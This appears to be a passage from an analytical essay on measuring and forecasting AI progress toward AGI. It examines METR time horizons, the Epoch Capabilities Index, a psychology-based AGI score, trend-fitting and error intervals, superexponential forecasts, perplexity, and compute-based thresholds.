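Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. This is evidence that progress isn't confined to the tidiest problems. However, even the messiest task was scored automatically, so the comparison can't show how fast models improve at work that needs a human judge.

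Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement from METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show that the models' strength in software doesn't carry over fully to judgement. Their judgement could still be improving, because the design task may have been too hard to detect smaller gains.

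METR has also tried to measure open-ended research in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a human researcher would produce the same improvement. The model is better value below that budget, and the human above it. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, though it considers this figure very uncertain. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 increased training speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

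This progress is slow compared with growth in the time horizon, but the models started from a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, so the easy improvements were gone. The test is therefore a good measure of whether AI can advance a mature research project, but not of how it would do on a new one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's curve with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, and finds far shorter horizons there. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Real work is a better guide to usefulness than a test is, but employees tend to give a better model harder and vaguer assignments, which can hide some of its improvement. Naam's data are strong evidence against reading METR's horizon as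 the length of an ordinary work assignment that a model can complete, but weaker evidence about how fast ability is growing.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index doesn't need human working times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that each model has one capability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the test is

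score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the formula behind the floor effect, with an added slope that describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes the test's difficulty. The slope is steeper when the questions are all about equally hard than when some are easy and others hard.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the 6,802 they would have had if every model had taken every test. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit these scores. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and fixed that test's slope at 1.

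The method can compare two tests that have no model in common, as long as other results link them. In this invented example, all the slopes are 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | 27% | Not tested |
| New model | Not tested | 73% | 27% |

A score of 73% means a model is one unit above the difficulty of the test, and 27% means it is one unit below. The old model therefore has a capability of 1, and the middle test has a difficulty of 2. The new model is one unit above the middle test, at 3, and the hard test is one unit above the new model, at 4. No model took both the easy test and the hard test, but the formula places the two tests four units apart and predicts that the old model would score about 5% on the hard one.

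With real data, every link in such a chain adds some error. The difficulty estimates for the newest tests are the least certain. Few models have done well on those tests yet, so Ho and colleagues suspect that these estimates are too high. Later results can therefore change the estimates for earlier models and tests.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers mean little by themselves, and suggest comparing differences in score with the gap between two familiar models. The published index uses the same method but larger numbers. Its best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra was thus about 70% as large as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it took OpenAI 13 months instead of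 29.

The index includes tests of science, mathematics, coding and images, a wider range than METR's horizon covers. Its main weakness is that it assumes one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They found that several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on a geography test with images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the geography test. Two models with the same index value can therefore be good at different things.

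The choice of tests matters just as much. The formula measures what the existing tests have in common, so it misses any ability that none of them requires. If test designers prefer questions whose answers a computer can check, the index will mostly measure the ability to answer such questions.

Ho and colleagues found that the index closely tracks METR's time horizons. It accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and their conversion formula gives horizons of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own values. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the years will correlate, even if they measure different things. A stricter check would compare models released within the same few months and see whether those with a higher index also had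 a longer horizon.

### An AGI score from human psychology

METR's horizon and Epoch's index were built from the tests available for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues instead started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a theory of human intelligence that divides cognition into broad abilities. Psychologists derived these abilities from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate.

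According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and the AGI score leaves out six physical or sensory ones. These omissions fit a definition of AGI based on cognitive tasks. Each of the ten remaining abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points to the score.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
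| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain has parts with their own weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other minds are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. People grade the parts by hand with whatever tests they think are best at the time. Because the questions aren't fixed, it is harder for a developer to train a model specifically for them, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

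Because the score takes its domains from psychology, nobody can drop one after seeing how a model performs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the score for this, but notes that its designers still choose the tests and weights. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would also be reasonable.

Of the 30-point rise, 10 points came from vision and hearing, in which GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. If the designers had given vision and hearing less weight, the rise would have been smaller for the same two models.

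A deeper problem, illustrated by Roitblat's vocabulary example, is that a test can indicate a range of abilities in people but not in a machine. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult.

Developers can also make up for a missing ability with a different one, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store new memories may reread a long record of earlier work for each question. This can work well for hours, but they argue that it fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. They warn that such workarounds can make AGI look closer than it is.

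The total can hide these gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects to the ordinary average for this reason. One alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, which is zero if any domain scores zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0% on that measure, so the same results can show rapid progress or none, depending on which average is used.

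The geometric mean understates a model's general capability if a workaround can replace the missing ability, while the ordinary average overstates it if that ability is essential. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the scores for all ten domains, which is sensible but doesn't give a forecaster one curve to extend. Even with a single score, two models would be too few to establish a trend, because a straight line fits any two points.

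### What remains of the no-curve objection

These measures counter the claim that AI's general progress can't be quantified. Other researchers can repeat METR's and Epoch's calculations, and the results help predict how a model will do on tasks the calculations didn't include. The measures may capture general intelligence imperfectly, but critics now have to explain what is wrong with them.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. Test scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

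The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data is a good example of his point, which also applies to Epoch's index. One more unit always has the same effect in Epoch's formula, but only because Ho and colleagues chose that formula. A different formula could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, and progress that looked steady might then seem to speed up or slow down.

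This weakens claims that intelligence itself is growing exponentially. It matters less for predicting when a model will reach a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks. That forecast requires the measured horizon to keep following its past trend, but it doesn't require each doubling to represent the same gain in intelligence.

METR's horizon and Epoch's index have both risen for years, which contradicts the claim that progress is flat. The claim is consistent with one part of the AGI score, long-term memory storage, where both scores are zero. Those zeros could be a floor effect, but they are some measured support for the view that AI can't learn continually.

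The strongest objection to these curves is that they don't measure generality. METR's horizon is based mostly on software tasks, and Epoch's index depends on which tests people have written. The AGI score covers the widest range of abilities, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that covering many domains is different from coping with conditions unlike those in training. A system could learn each of the score's ten domains separately and still fail in an eleventh.

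None of the three shows how efficiently a system learns something new, which is how Chollet defines intelligence. The AGI score comes closest, since memory storage and adaptation together make up 11 of its 100 points. GPT-5 scored zero on both. Full marks on them would show that a system can learn, but not how much practice it needs.

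## Fitting the line and stating the error

Two forecasters can use the same METR horizons and get dates years apart, because each has to choose which models to include, which year to start from, what scale to use and what shape of curve to fit. They also have to say how far off their dates could be. AI's record is too short to settle that, but researchers have tested similar forecasts on technologies with longer records.

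### Which models and which years

Forecasters usually want the trend for the best AI available, so they keep only the models that set a record when they came out. If the measurements are noisy, a model can set a record partly by luck, and later, lower scores won't remove it from the series. The tester may also have missed some record-holders. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no horizon. One missing model may not matter much, because the leading developers' models are similarly capable. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models on their capability index were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the rate they measured.

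The starting year matters more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with more tasks, estimates that the horizon doubles every 196 days using data since 2019, every 131 days using data since 2023 and every 89 days using data since 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. METR's interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the other two estimates, so changing the starting year can shift the estimate by more than its stated error.

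A trend line that starts late captures the current pace but is fitted to fewer models. Starting earlier adds data, but they are less consistent. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on its newer tasks, so its longest trend joins old measurements to new ones. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. Two early versions of GPT-4 did worse on the new tasks and GPT-5 did better, which made the line steeper.

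Forecasters also disagree about how to interpret the recent speed-up. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, takes up a large share of computing spending. A forecaster can therefore accept the recent rate without assuming it will last for years.

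Another post on the forum, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, argues that the trend is visible over several years but that METR's measurements are too noisy to show it over shorter periods. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously more capable, yet the two models' confidence intervals overlap substantially. This is a good reason not to rely on the 89-day rate alone.

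### Ordinary or logarithmic scale

The same two measurements can give very different forecasts on different scales. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3.6 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours six months later. A straight line through these points on an ordinary scale rises by 8.4 hours every six months and reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in 2035. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line doubles every 104 days and reaches 167 hours in March 2027.

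Past data can help to choose between curves. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models from early 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also rejected an S-curve because the data showed no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the measurements can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Whether progress counts as exponential also depends on the unit. The best scores on Ho and colleagues' index rise in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). In their conversion formula, each unit multiplies the time horizon by 40, so steady growth on the index is exponential growth in hours. If the line continues, the index reaches about 4.4 in October 2028, which the formula converts to roughly 1,900 hours, or almost a year of full-time work. The paper gives a horizon of 17 weeks, which would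 be about 2,900 hours if it counts all 168 hours in a week, as it seems to. A small difference in the index score is enough to explain the gap, since 0.1 units changes the horizon by 45%.

The logarithmic scale also has a problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. A trend that begins with GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, starts inside that range, so part of the fast growth since 2023 may reflect tasks that are longer but not much harder.

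### From 12 hours to a month and a year of work

A full projection starts with Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours in February 2026. A work-month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, so reaching it takes log₂ 13.9, or about 3.8, doublings. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time in days gives the number of days to wait.

| Data used | Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
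|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

Changing only the starting year of the fit moves the forecast date for work-month tasks by 13 months and for work-year tasks by 26. The gap grows as the forecast extends further, because any error in the doubling time is added again with each doubling. These dates are for a 50% success rate on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, and whether completing tasks of either length would amount to AGI is a separate question.

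This projection uses doubling times from January 2026 and a 12-hour horizon measured after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. The mistake had made METR's fitted curves too shallow, which raised recent models' horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models, so the January doubling times are slightly too short. The error is probably small, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and the series since 2024 covers more than seven doublings. A dashboard by Poleg, which uses a later METR results file, shows doubling times of about 188 days for all the data and 129 days since 2023.

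The 12-hour figure is uncertain too. METR recalculated it without the tasks that had appeared in public and got 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

METR also tried replacing the model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores. This lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was better than the real one. A few failures on easy tasks make METR's fitted curve shallower, so removing them steepens the curve and it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

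In METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors warns that many people overstate its precision. But starting from 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours adds only about three quarters of a doubling, which delays every date in the table by two to five months.

### How far off such forecasts have been

An interval for the date should allow for changes in the trend as well as errors in measuring it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimates how large these changes tend to be from the falling costs of many technologies.

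An ordinary trend line treats each departure from the line as temporary. If a technology has a bad year, the forecaster expects it to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock. In this model, a technology that has a bad year stays behind unless later good luck makes up for it. The forecaster starts from the latest value instead of the line and adds μ for each year ahead. The estimate of μ depends only on the first and last values in the record, because the average yearly change is the total change divided by the number of years.

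Let K be the typical size of the shocks, estimated as the standard deviation of the past yearly changes. With m past changes and a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error in the logarithm is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true rate. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the rate. It grows faster than τ as the forecast extends further ahead, but shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in the middle allows for uncertainty about K. For a forecast ten years ahead, the typical error is about 7.7 times K with five past changes and 3.8 times K with thirty.

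To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from various past dates, using only the data available at the time. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, looking up to 20 years ahead and basing each forecast on five yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because fast and slow years tend to come in runs. Adding one number to the formula to account for this, the same for every technology, made the predicted errors match the real ones.

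These tests give some support to trend forecasting, since a simple rule worked about as well as it should have for a wide variety of products. They may slightly overstate its accuracy, though. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because their improvement over the full record wasn't statistically significant, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which trends would fail. Even among the remaining 53, progress over the longest forecast periods was slightly slower than predicted.

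A realistic error interval can be wide even for a technology with a good record. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond expected it to keep falling at that rate. Even with 33 yearly changes as data, they estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Which law predicts best

Farmer and Lafond assume that progress depends on time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had earlier compared this assumption with five others on 62 technologies. The time-based assumption is a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially over time. Under Wright's law, which an engineer proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the number of units ever made doubles. Under Goddard's law, cost depends on how many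 units the industry makes per year, which reflects economies of scale. The other three are combinations or variants of these.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They did about equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If the total number of units produced doubles every three years, "10% cheaper with every doubling" and "10% cheaper every three years" are the same forecast. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law was only slightly better, and that the two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

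The law that performed worst was proposed by the economist William Nordhaus and combined Wright's and Moore's. It fitted past data well, but its errors on new data were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. They call this overfitting, which happens when a flexible formula matches chance variation in past data as well as the trend. So if a complicated curve fits METR's past horizons well, that is only weak evidence that it will predict future ones.

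They also found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A forecaster judging an AI trend's reliability would learn more from how erratic that trend has been than from the choice between two reasonable laws.

### An interval for the AI trend

Farmer and Lafond's formula needs evenly spaced data. The table gives METR's approximate horizon for a leading model every six months and the number of doublings since the previous entry.

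| Date | Model | Horizon | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 (November version) | 3.6 minutes | 0.0 |
| June 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 0.5 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | 3.0 |
| June 2025 | o3 | 121 minutes | 1.6 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 1.4 |

The average is 1.3 doublings per half-year, or one every 140 days, and the standard deviation is 1.15. The shocks are nearly as large as the trend. With only five changes, the formula's 80% interval extends 1.53 × K × √(τ + τ²/5) on either side of the forecast, where τ now counts half-years. (The 1.53 comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in K.)

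With a starting value of 12 hours in February 2026, the central forecast for February 2027 is 73 hours, with an 80% interval from about 10 to 560 hours. For February 2028, the central forecast is about 440 hours, and the interval runs from 17 to nearly 12,000 hours. The trend reaches a work-month in July 2027, with an 80% interval from September 2026 to the middle of 2031.

This interval may be too wide. The formula treats measurement errors as real changes in the pace, and METR's are large. Almost all the variation also comes from the first three changes, two of which show hardly any growth. But for other technologies, squared errors were twice as large as the formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. If that relationship held for AI, a trend this fast would have yearly shocks of about two doublings, compared with 1.6 for the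 series in the table. No technology in their data improved as quickly as METR's horizon, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the interval's width isn't just an accident of the five changes.

METR's own first projection, in March 2025, was much narrower, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 for reaching a horizon of one work-month. The interval allowed for noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models, but not for future changes in the trend, which METR said were among the main sources of its uncertainty. Such an interval shows how well the data determine the past trend, so quoting it as the range of likely dates assumes that the trend won't change.

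The trend still has some use despite the random-walk interval. The interval's central date is in 2027, and it is compatible with both very fast progress and several more years of waiting. The precise months in the earlier projection show what each assumption implies, not how accurate the forecast is.

### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters think the doubling time will keep shrinking. The best-known such forecast comes from the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. Part of the model extended the trend in METR's horizons to the point where AI could do the work of the best human programmers. It gave substantial weight to a faster-than-exponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

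If the first doubling takes T days, the next ones take 0.9T, 0.81T and so on. Infinitely many doublings add up to a finite time:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T

If T is 131 days, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 grows to a work-month by April 2027, two months earlier than on the exponential. It reaches a work-year in January 2028, about eight months earlier, and the horizon becomes infinite by September 2029. This resembles the hyperbolic growth in Schmidhuber's series of historical events, and the formula itself determines the end date.

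In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main objections was that the shape of the curve determined the result almost regardless of the data. The total time, 10T, doesn't depend on the starting horizon. If today's best model could only manage tasks that take a twentieth of a second instead of 12 hours, but the first doubling still took 131 days, the horizon would still become infinite in September 2029. Titotal showed that the actual model also gave similar dates even when today's horizon was set to a tiny fraction of a second.

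The date depends heavily on the 10%. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in April 2033, and if it takes 15% less, in June 2028. Titotal argued that little evidence supported the particular curve and that it matched METR's earlier data badly. Running the example backwards from 12 hours puts a two-second horizon in 2013, but GPT-2, which had that horizon, came out in 2019.

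A defender can fix this by shortening the first doubling from 131 days to about 72, which makes the 10% curve pass through both GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The past data therefore don't rule out this kind of curve. But the change also moves the infinite horizon to early 2028, so a forecaster who can adjust both the first doubling and the percentage has a lot of freedom.

In his reply, Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections, and the revised model gave somewhat later dates. He defended the faster-than-exponential curve mainly by arguing that later doublings of the horizon may be easier than earlier ones, because a person who can manage a two-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a four-year one. An AI that could do tasks of any length as well as people do would also have an infinite horizon without having infinite ability, so the horizon would have to grow faster than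 any exponential at some point before such an AI appeared. Lifland also pointed to the faster growth since 2024.

The argument about skills is a good reason to consider such curves, and it answers the objection that an infinite horizon is absurd. But it doesn't establish when the speed-up begins or how strong it is, and the predicted date depends on both. The faster growth since 2024 could be the start of a steady acceleration or a single jump to a new constant rate.

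After a single jump, the doubling time should stay near 89 days, while on the 10% curve it should fall by about a third after four more doublings and by more than half after eight. To tell the two explanations apart, METR would need reliable measurements of much longer tasks. Its January 2026 collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, with measured human times for five of them.

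## Deciding what height on the curve counts as general intelligence

Forecasters can't get a date for AGI from a trend line until they decide what height on the line counts as AGI. METR's curve may show when a model will complete month-long software tasks half the time, but not whether that model would be an AGI. Forecasters have set the threshold by comparing AI with brains, by judging what a job requires, or by picking a test score.

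### Perplexity and chess

In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that a line which has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But they object that people want to know what AI will be able to do when the line reaches a given height, and nobody knows which height goes with which ability. In their example, developers can extend a line of perplexity scores, which measure how well a language model predicts text, but they have to build a model with a given score to find out how well it plays chess.

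A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens each time. Developers also call log-perplexity the loss, and they train a model by lowering it.

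Because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, it can hide large changes in one skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a chess move, and a new model lowers the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. That model typically gives the correct move a probability of 37% instead of 5%, but this improvement lowers the overall loss by only 0.0002.

A game also takes many moves. If a model plays a legal move 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make 40 legal moves in a row in about 1.5% of games. At 99%, it will do so in 67% of games. Small, steady gains in the rate of legal moves can therefore look like a sudden ability to play chess.

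### What OpenAI's loss figures predict

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses, so the objection can be checked against real data. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should adopt the loss as a common measure of progress. The table combines the paper's figures with those in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The middle column converts each loss to the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

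| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

Pachocki thinks this one number largely describes the range of abilities his models have shown. But he also writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that those abilities would appear at those values. This is nearly what Yudkowsky and Soares claim, even though Pachocki wants the industry to rely on the measure.

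The relationship between loss and ability has also changed over time. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 and METR's time horizon grew about eightfold. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. That rate implies a fall of only about 0.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the horizon grew roughly fiftyfold. One likely reason is that newer models reason at length before answering. OpenAI acknowledges in a post that such reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

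Even the date when the curve will reach the next height is uncertain. Cotra and Denain find that since February 2026 the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new pace and almost three years at the old one.

A forecaster can respond to this objection by fitting a curve to the losses and test scores of past models. This is reasonable for abilities that existing models already have in part. But people don't agree that any existing system is an AGI, so the curve has no data point for AGI. The objection is therefore much stronger against a predicted date for AGI than against a forecast of next year's test scores.

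### Cotra's brain-based thresholds

Computing power is an older proxy than loss. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity because much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which raw computing power doesn't measure. Forecasters account for this by using "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

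Ajeya Cotra, who also co-wrote METR's analysis of the loss, used effective compute in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computing it would take to train a mind like a human one, whereas Kurzweil had estimated how much it would take to run one. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 reassessment, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology. Her main guesses started from the computing power of a human brain and varied the time over which the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another guess counted the computing done by every animal brain in evolutionary history.

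The argument for these numbers is that brains are the only known example of general intelligence, so the computing behind them gives some indication of how much a machine needs. But evolution and brains don't work like AI training, and a machine could need far more computing or far less. Cotra's range was so wide because she accounted for this uncertainty.

The reassessment rules out the shortest planning time, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. It also questions whether AGI would have to plan over years, since most human projects are shorter or can be split up. For example, it suggests that the average employee of an AI company may stay less than a year, yet a succession of such employees does valuable work. This example is weaker than it sounds, because those employees inherit plans and records from a company that lasts for years. A machine that replaced the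 whole company would have to maintain them itself.

The choice of anchor made little difference to Cotra's forecast. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the one based on a human brain that plans over hours to days barely changes the result. The date she forecast, in the 2050s, now looks late mainly because she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

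Most of that error came from underestimating how fast algorithms improve. Cotra relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, about 30% a year, for the kind of AI she was forecasting. The actual figure was about 200%. According to the reassessment, measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and this image test was an easy one. This variation is a problem for setting thresholds as well as estimating growth rates, because the same increase in effective compute can improve performance on different tasks by very different amounts.

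Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The table shows when training would reach that level, and how that date changes if the true requirement is 1,000 times higher.

| Growth per year | A trillion times GPT-3 | 1,000 times more than that |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 2042 | 2047 |
| 10.7-fold | 2032 | 2035 |

Correcting the growth rate moves the first date by ten years. Raising the threshold a thousandfold delays it by five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. In the reassessment, John Crox gets a similar result for Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, where using the measured growth rates moves the date from 2043 to 2030.

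None of this shows that the threshold was right. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure more or less settled the date in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher growth rate, she would have changed some other number to keep the date respectable. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, answered that Cotra had only one usable study of algorithmic progress and that her other estimates were more or less correct. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra later moved her forecast earlier, she made about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Those changes show that a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date, though they don't show bias.

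### The horizon needed for an automated coder

A time horizon seems easier to interpret than an amount of computing, because people know what a day's or a year's work is. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses METR's horizon in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) to predict a narrower milestone than AGI, called the "automated coder". An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

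In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year. He attributed the change to how impressive he found one model, Claude Opus 4.6. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

A plain exponential illustrates only the relative size of the two changes, because Kokotajlo's model allows for accelerating growth. If Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours, a horizon of three 2,000-hour working years is 11.3 doublings away. The faster doubling time brings the date forward by 17 months, and the lower threshold by another six. Kokotajlo's own forecast moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

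It was reasonable for Kokotajlo to lower the threshold because of Opus 4.6, even though the same model also extended the line, if it was more useful than he had expected from a model with its horizon. He was then learning what a height on the curve means by looking at a model that had reached it, as Yudkowsky and Soares say people must. But he still had to guess what a one-year horizon would mean, because no model had one.

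In a reply to a commenter, Scott Alexander gives a general argument for a threshold of this size. He writes that AI and people are now about equal on six-hour tasks and that this length doubles about every five months. In five years they would be equal on tasks that take months to years, "which seems like enough time to do most things that humans do". His figures give twelve doublings, or about 12 years of full-time work, so his conclusion would hold even if the threshold were considerably higher. His argument still assumes that length is the main difference between the tasks AI can do and those it can't.

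That assumption is doubtful even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on one class of easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a ratio of about four. At a ratio of 20, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a 240-hour horizon, or six working weeks, on the easily checked ones. A threshold of "one year" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies which tasks it refers to.

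It is also unclear how much automation follows from a long horizon. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that even if AI managed month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, full automation of AI research would be unlikely to follow quickly.

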